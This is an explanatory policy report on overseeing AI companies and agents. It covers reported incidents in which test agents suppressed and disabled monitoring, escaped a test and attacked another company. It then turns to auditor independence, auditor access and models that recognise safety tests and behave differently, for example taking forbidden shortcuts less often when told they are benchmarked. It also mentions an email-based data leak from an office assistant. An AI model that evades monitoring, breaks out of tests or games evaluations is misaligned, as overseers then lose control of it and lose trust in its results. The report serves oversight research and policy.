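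In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Monitoring is one of the four parts of OpenAI's plan, so these failures are a good reason for someone outside the company to test the monitoring.

### California's AI law did not apply

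At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage fell short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The rule on models that deceive their developers didn't require a report either, because the agents were taking a safety evaluation at the time.

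The office therefore had no report to examine and no basis for demanding one. It later told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law, and reports of minor breaches could overwhelm a state office. But this was not a routine breach, because hundreds of agents escaped from a test and jointly attacked another company. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed didn't trigger the law either.

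Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She noted that no company's models had met its risk thresholds when the law passed. An office that receives no reports can't tell whether companies have nothing to report or are failing to report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. But the annual audits it required may not have prevented it. An auditor visiting in April would have been too early to see the message board, and one visiting in June would have found it only by looking at research systems as well as policies. A requirement to report serious escapes from testing would have addressed this incident more directly.

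OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request may be partly commercial, since a tougher law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. Still, it suggests that united opposition from large developers is no longer the main obstacle to a broader reporting rule.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general can investigate a company under general laws that protect consumers and the public, even without an AI law. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) on the 30th. Separately, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states that accused OpenAI of failing to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

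Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, such as letting a factory poison a river. The second is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions.

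OpenAI has itself described much of the factual background, including the warnings in May, the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. Bonta alleges that what happened was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and that OpenAI broke its own policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If this is accurate, it bears on whether Hugging Face was part of a wider pattern, a question the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to examine. The announcement calls these "cyber incidents", but a loss of control need not involve an attack on an outsider. Until the details are public, the figure does not establish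 that there were 80 more victims like Hugging Face.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

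If Bonta is right, he got less detail about the agents by using his legal power to demand evidence than METR and Redwood got by invitation. The comparison is a little unfair because he was asking about many more incidents and his questions could lead to penalties, which gives a company good reason to let its lawyers control the answers. A subpoena is also much stronger once a judge orders compliance, and the lawsuit gives Bonta another way to obtain documents. But patients in the UnitedHealth case waited more than two years for such an order.

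The fines California can seek are small. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing that the METR and Redwood investigators used. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a separate one.

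The other remedies could hurt OpenAI far more. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls dangerous. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its strongest models could slow its research, which would probably hurt it more than any likely fine. The lawsuit has not visibly slowed the company so far, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra around the time Bonta sued.

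Members of Congress have had less success. Mission Local reports that they demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a company can legally decline a request from individual members. On 24 September, 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to create a federal system that would give government investigators a broad mandate and direct access to a company's records after an incident. Under such a system, government investigators would have had the authority to ask the questions that the METR and Redwood investigators had to leave out.

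### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission can impose much larger fines, but it may not have jurisdiction over the models that mattered most. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin, and the Commission sent further questions in November.

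Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The main uncertainty, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack, so it can plausibly argue that this model is exempt.

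GPT-5.6 Sol gives the Commission a stronger case because OpenAI was already selling it. But the model accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and OpenAI could argue that a test version without the usual safeguards is different from the product. The Commission can avoid some of this dispute by asking how OpenAI secures and monitors the models it sells, since weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems may affect those models too.

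If the exemption does cover the attack, the Commission has the least power before a model's release, when the risk may be greatest. Developers often test their most capable models months before release with safeguards switched off. Lawmakers wrote the exemption to spare research the paperwork a product needs, which made sense when a failed test stayed in the laboratory. But an agent that can leave a test and enter another company's computers can harm people who would never have used the finished product.

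### The overseers compared

By early December 2026, none of these overseers had announced a fine or won a court order against OpenAI over the break-in.

| Overseer | Access | Power to compel | Cost imposed so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Its own systems and logs | Could block the agents, but would have to sue for anything more | Publicity, which made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent |
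| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews with nine researchers | None; OpenAI set the scope and could redact | Embarrassing findings about the agents |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No incident report | None here, because SB 53 did not apply | None |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's answers to subpoenas, which he calls inadequate | Subpoenas, and court orders if a judge agrees | Legal expense and publicity; penalties undecided |
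| Members of Congress | Few of the records they requested | Committee subpoenas, but not letters from individual members | Little beyond publicity |
| European Commission | Documents the companies volunteered, and any answers to its questions | Fines and access to models, if the AI Act applies | The work of answering its questions |

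## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the examiner

OpenAI chose the outsiders who saw the most evidence about the break-in, and the companies that signed the White House accord also choose their own evaluators. Factories, banks, employers and social media platforms have hired their own examiners for years, and researchers have checked some of those examiners' work.

### Audits that comfort without checking

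In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against relying on audits. He wrote about Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not easily judge whether a lecturer taught well, so they checked whether the university had a procedure for monitoring its teaching and whether staff had filled in the forms. Organisations learned to produce records that suited these checks. Power argued that audits could then become rituals that comforted ministers and the public but gave them little information about the work itself. When an audited organisation failed, the usual response was to call for more audits.

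Power's objection is broader than the common worry that auditors go easy on clients who can replace them, because it applies even when everyone is honest. An auditor could confirm that an insurer has a written policy on human review, a committee that meets monthly and a signature on every file, and never learn how many refusals by the insurer's agent were wrong. An auditor chosen and paid by the state could make the same mistake.

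Defenders of company-paid audits reply that an auditor sells credibility. If readers stop believing her reports, companies have little reason to hire her, and a large audit firm that is lenient with one client risks its income from all the others. Under professional rules, she can also lose her licence for signing a false report. Repeat business can help too, because an auditor who returns every year learns where a company's problems usually are.

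An examiner who wants repeat business has a reputation to protect, but that did not keep the accounting firm Arthur Andersen honest. In 2000, Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, out of roughly $9 billion in annual revenue, so its reputation was worth far more to it than Enron's fees. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that client far more than the firm did. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and it collapsed in 2002.

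### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test so far is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator.

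Gujarat already had many of the professional rules that defenders of such audits rely on. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and didn't let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

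The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They had independent engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
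- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules near the end of the second year to count false passes. They compared the auditor's and the college's readings for the same pollutant at the same plant. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit.

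Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limit at these plants, while the auditors reported 85%. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, about a third of their passes were false under the old rules, compared with 8% under the new ones. On the same assumption, they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones.

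Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

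Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the back-checks or the accuracy bonus. Some results hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and audit firms that had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win clients. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the readings as before. So the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough by itself.

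Gujarat's auditors also had an advantage that most AI auditors lack, since two people could measure the same outlet days apart and compare both results with a legal limit. The experiment is strong evidence that many auditors will skew a measurement in favor of a client who can replace them. It doesn't test Power's harder case, in which the auditor never measures what matters.

### Credit ratings and inspections of audit firms

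Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, failed at much greater expense. Before 2008, the banks that assembled mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could go to a rival for a better rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because many people who had nothing to sell also misjudged the housing market.

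Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to showing it. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that assessed the same kind of complex debt security. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than it used in the ratings it sold. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

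American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the public board set up after Enron inspects the auditors' work. This is similar to adopting Gujarat's back-checks without random assignment or central payment. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that refused. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Countries that refused may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Still, it suggests that inspecting auditors helps even when their clients pay them.

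### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission and pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

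For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer judges whether it uses the tool in one of these ways. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

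Several auditors told researchers that some employers had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawyer might reasonably consider that a bigger risk than a fine of up to $1,500 a day. These employers didn't need a lenient auditor because they controlled whether anyone saw the report.

A larger collection of audits gives a mixed picture of the auditors. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published audits from 11 auditors. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so auditors paid by companies did report unfavourable numbers, some of which became public. Other audits were close to Power's rituals. Some used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which couldn't show how the tool treats real people. One auditor stated whether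 tools had "passed" its standards even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, takes no fees from employers for reviewing their audits, but it did little better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's audit of the department, published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

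*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department had received very few complaints and didn't consistently use the technical help available from another city office. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department's record shows that an examiner can be financially independent and still miss most of the problems. Connecticut has since passed a law on hiring tools, effective October 2027, that borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits.

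### Europe's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform checks its auditor's skills and independence, following steps set by the European Commission. The Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

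Nearly all the first contracts went to KPMG, Deloitte and EY, three large accounting and consulting firms. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms.

Company-paid auditors failed nearly all the platforms they examined, so they were not simply telling clients what they wanted to hear. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff, counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round, in 2024. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that 19 of 23 platforms received negative opinions in the second round. The auditors knew that the Commission would read their reports and could investigate the same platforms itself, which may have made them more careful.

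However, a verdict that almost every platform receives does little to distinguish careful platforms from careless ones. Readers have to look at the details, and these are weakest on the most important subjects. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially the risks from algorithms that recommend content. An auditor can criticise a client over many smaller duties and still avoid the question with the most serious consequences for that client. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had similarly warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the standard methods of traditional audit firms could weaken more ambitious kinds of audit.

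FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, gave negative opinions on subjects that the European Commission was already investigating, including how X managed systemic risks. X then changed auditors while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons, but auditors elsewhere could easily conclude that FTI lost X as a client because its report was critical.

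It is hard to tell how much else the audits changed. A platform that receives a negative report has a month to say what it will do about the auditor's recommendations, or to justify doing something else. The Commission fined X in a case it had opened before the first audit reports existed.

### Money, access and future work

An examiner can depend on a company for access and future work as well as her fee. She depends on it for access if it can withhold documents or end the work early, and for future work if it decides whether she comes back next year or might one day offer her a job. The table compares several arrangements.

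| Arrangement | Does the company pay? | Can the company refuse access? | Does the company decide who comes next time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | Not without risking closure | Yes |
| Gujarat, new rules | No | Not without risking closure | No |
| New York's hiring audits | Yes | Partly, because the software's vendor may hold the data | Yes |
| Digital Services Act audits | Yes | No, the law requires cooperation | Yes |
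| METR at AI companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Yes | Yes |

METR has one less reason to please the companies it examines because it refuses payment, but those companies still decide what it sees and whether to invite it back. An unpaid examiner may care more about access than a paid one. A commercial auditor who loses a client can look for another, but only a few companies build the most advanced models. A nonprofit that exists to study those models would lose much of its purpose if all those companies shut it out.

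A legal right of access lets an auditor examine the company, but she may still soften her report to keep the contract, which is why X's change of auditor is worrying. Random assignment addresses this problem because she can't win the next job from the same company by writing a lenient report.

One drawback of assigning auditors is that a new auditor has to learn how a complicated company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to assign auditors for longer than a year. Assignment also wouldn't stop an evaluator from favoring a company they hope to work for one day, so AI auditors might need a waiting period before they could accept a job at a company they had audited.

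### A trial with AI auditors

There appears to be no comparable experiment with AI auditors, but a regulator could run one with companies that use agents to decide insurance claims. It would divide the companies at random into four groups. In two of the groups, each company would choose and pay its own auditor. In the other two, the regulator would assign an auditor at random and pay her from a levy on all the companies. One group of each kind would also face back-checks, in which a second team repeated a fifth of the audits without warning, and auditors who missed too much would lose their accreditation. The regulator could then see how much back-checks achieve with and without the change in who chooses and pays, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't show. (To separate choosing from paying, it would need more groups.)

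The trial would also need an independent measure of each agent's error rate. After each audit, the researchers could draw 400 of the agent's decisions at random and have experts judge them. An audit would count as a false pass if it put the error rate below the legal limit when the experts found it clearly above. The researchers would have to run this expert review in all four groups without telling the auditors, or the review would itself act as a back-check.

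If company-chosen auditors give false passes in 30% of audits and assigned auditors in 15%, the trial would need about 240 companies, half in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That would mean 96,000 expert judgments, which might cost more than the audits. Failing an audit would also have to hurt the company, for instance by getting its agent suspended. Otherwise companies would have no reason to pressure their auditors, and the auditors they chose would look more honest than they are.

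This design wouldn't work for the most advanced models, because only about a dozen developers make them. Each developer could instead have two teams examine the same model at the same time, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by a regulator, with neither team seeing the other's report. If the two kinds of team were equally strict, there would be only about a 2% chance of the assigned team being harsher in at least ten of twelve comparisons.

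Agreement between the teams would be harder to interpret. The company's chosen examiners might be honest, or both teams might have checked the same paperwork and missed the same faults. Planting faults that only real testing could reveal would help to tell these two cases apart.

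## How much outsiders must be able to see

An honest examiner whom the company can't replace will still miss a fault she has no way to see. Some people doubt that any outsider can see enough of an AI agent to judge it, whoever chooses and pays her. Kolt sets out their case by comparing AI agents with human agents, such as employees and investment advisers, who have always been hard to supervise.

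A client can rarely watch everything an adviser does, and often hires one because she lacks the knowledge to judge the work. AI agents make supervision harder because they may act faster and in greater numbers than anyone can follow, take steps that nobody would predict, and do jobs with no clear standard of success, such as running an online shop. If other AI agents supervise them, people may come to trust the arrangement too much, and a failure would then do more damage. Enforcement is also difficult, because an organisation that relies on an agent for vital work would lose a great deal by switching it off, and a sufficiently capable agent might resist.

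However, Kolt points out that agents are in some ways easier to examine than people. A developer can make an agent record its activity automatically, read the reasoning it writes before acting, and run experiments that nobody could run on an employee. For example, an examiner could give an insurer's agent the same claim a thousand times and change only the claimant's age. These methods are available to whoever controls the agent, so external oversight depends heavily on how many of them outsiders can use too.

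### What each kind of access can answer

Outsiders can have roughly four kinds of access. An examiner who can see only outputs can send the agent tasks and see what it does, as a customer could. With access to the model's internals, she can also read its written reasoning, its weights, and its internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Training records show which data and rewards the developer used, and documents and interviews show what people at the company knew and decided. The table applies each kind of access to a claims agent that wrongly declines claims when a hospital replies late.

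| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Does the agent decline more test claims when the hospital's reply is late? | Does it have faults in situations that nobody thought to test? |
| Reasoning, internal activity and weights | Does the model's internal activity differ between test claims and real ones? | Which part of its training produced the fault? |
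| Training records | Did the developer reward the model for closing claims quickly? | How often does the finished agent wrongly decline claims at this insurer? |
| Documents and staff | Who knew about the fault, and who decided to leave it? | Does the agent have faults that nobody at the company has noticed? |

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they see only its outputs. A 2025 experiment, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), gives this view some support. Auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the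 difference.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each probe could access, how many of the model's answers it had to work with, and how large the probe was, and ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

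In the first task, the probes estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models for this. Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more answers reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smaller probes. Looking inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because a gap between two groups is a fact about the model's answers.

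In the second task, the probes had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or cheated by substituting its answer to a different one. The researchers scored them by how often they would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random real one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 50% however much data or computing power they had. The average rose to roughly 69% as probes saw more of the models' workings.

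The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the layer of internal activity closest to the output added 13 points on average, and each deeper layer added a point or less. More transcripts could replace much of this access but not all of it. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity scored 90%, slightly below the 92% for probes with 100 transcripts and one layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 98%.

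A company that won't hand over its weights might therefore agree to release one layer's activity, and the examiner would lose little. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and access, their average score fell from 99% to 67%, and more access or data lowered their scores on some kinds of lie. They may have learned quirks of the original lies.

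This fall makes passing the probe much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie, and a probe wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If its suspicion ratings for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a reply that passes a 99% probe has about a 0.3% chance of being a lie. For a reply that passes a 67% probe, the chance is more than 8%, close to the 10% chance before the check.

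The study covers only three tasks, two of them on tiny models, and none of the audits examined an agent using tools. The researchers trained the probes on lies they had instructed models to tell, which may differ from lies that nobody asked for. The experiment also didn't test access to weights, training records or company documents, and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. Even so, the results are evidence against a single access rule for every audit. A regulator checking a claims agent for discrimination should mainly pay for more test claims, but one that suspects a developer of swapping answers needs to see inside the model.

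### Following an agent at work

An audit may last a few weeks, but an agent can keep deciding claims for years. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to track agents in use.

The first is an agent identifier, a label that an agent attaches to its messages or requests. It might reveal only that some agent sent a request for medical records, or it might identify the particular agent and the companies behind it. It could also come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions, test results and past incidents. A hospital could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. In a country with a register like the one Hadfield proposes, the hospital could use the identifier to look up the agent's entry.

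Real-time monitoring uses software to check an agent's actions as they happen and pause any that look wrong. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on payments or a ban on sharing patients' data, and doesn't require anyone to store the data it checks. It can also combine information about many agents, which helps detect price collusion that isn't apparent from any one agent's actions. But it catches only problems that software can recognise immediately.

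Activity logs help with harms that become clear over time. If a letting agency's AI agent ignores enquiries from tenants with foreign surnames, no single unanswered enquiry breaks an obvious rule, but a regulator could find the pattern in a year of logs.

All three measures are easiest to apply when a company runs the agent as a service, because the company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. People who download a model and run it on their own computers can skip all three. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers might notice very large operations of this kind, though small ones would be hard to find.

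*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an accident into flaws in the system, problems in its surroundings, and mistakes the agent made in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. To tell these apart, an investigator needs, in addition to a record of the agent's actions, its instructions, everything it received, its written reasoning, any errors in its tools, and a record of recent changes to the system. Repeating the incident also requires the same version of the model with the same settings. In the injured worker's case, such records could show whether the agent never received her scan or misread it.

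Public information is rarely this detailed. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could get confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending its user an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices omitted details of how the assistant had processed the email, so outsiders couldn't properly judge whether the fix removed the cause.

Developers can also delete logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A worker who waits two months for an answer might find that the developer has deleted its record, and would then have to rely on the insurer having kept its own. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

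### What agent developers disclose

The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, shows how little of this information was public at the end of 2025.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| The developer discloses no results from its own safety tests | 25 |
| A safety document covers the agent itself and not only the underlying model | 4 |
| Public information confirms third-party testing | 3 |
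| The agent provides a detailed record of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| The developer publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| The agent signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| The developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Of the 240 entries covering eight safety topics for each of 30 agents, 135 were blank. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics. Six agents appeared to websites much like a person using an ordinary browser, whereas Chan and colleagues want identifiers that show a website it is dealing with an agent.

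The Index relies on public information and what companies chose to add, so a blank entry doesn't show that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The count of ten agents with detailed records may also overstate what third parties can see, because a record on a user's screen doesn't help a worker whose claim an agent refused.

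### When a model recognises a test

Test results are a good guide to real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and models are getting better at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would score 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

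A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

Some newer results are more worrying. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticises the company for barely estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that did measure a change. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions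 mentioned that it was in a benchmark. For its predecessor, the figures were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one test environment, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

Models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found this in all six models they discuss in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models may therefore have done badly partly because they misjudged what the test was for.

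In a market where one agent in ten is unsafe, the auditor who flags 80% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones leaves a 2.4% risk that an agent that passes is unsafe. If half of the unsafe agents recognise her audit and behave like safe ones until it ends, she flags only 45% of the unsafe agents, and the risk after a pass rises to 6.4%. If all of them do this, the risk after a pass is 10%, the same as before the audit. Running more trials wouldn't help, because even 300 clean ones show a low failure rate only under conditions that the agent takes for a test. But if an agent behaves worse in tests, as OpenAI's models did, a pass is more reassuring than it looks and a failure is less alarming.

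An overseer who doesn't know which way an agent's behaviour shifts during testing should give the test results less weight. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was probably more useful than issuing a favourable report that readers would have taken at face value.

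Better access gives an examiner two ways to deal with models that recognize tests. She could look at a model's internal activity, which differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines. This would give her some chance of noticing when a model treats her test as a test. She could also compare test results with logs of real use. Hsu and Arnesen could do this because they work at OpenAI, but an outsider would need a right to see the logs.

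An agent's written reasoning is a less dependable guide because, like a model's explanation of its own decisions, it can mislead. Li and colleagues note that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kolt also cites the worry that agents may write thousands of words for each action, more than a user could keep up with. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models. The warning is about monitoring in general, so it is only indirect evidence that newer models' reasoning has become harder to read.

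### Secrets, privacy and secure rooms

Every kind of access carries some risk for the company. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary outputs to extract training data from models and to train cheaper imitations. Losing the weights would be worse, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards.

Logs mainly put other people's privacy at risk. A claims agent's logs contain the medical details of patients who never chose to deal with it, and a government with access to everyone's agents could use them for surveillance. Chan and colleagues would therefore limit how many records an overseer sees and how detailed they are. A regulator checking how often an agent refuses claims may need only totals, but someone investigating one worker's claim needs her file. An independent adjudicator could approve requests for records that identify people.

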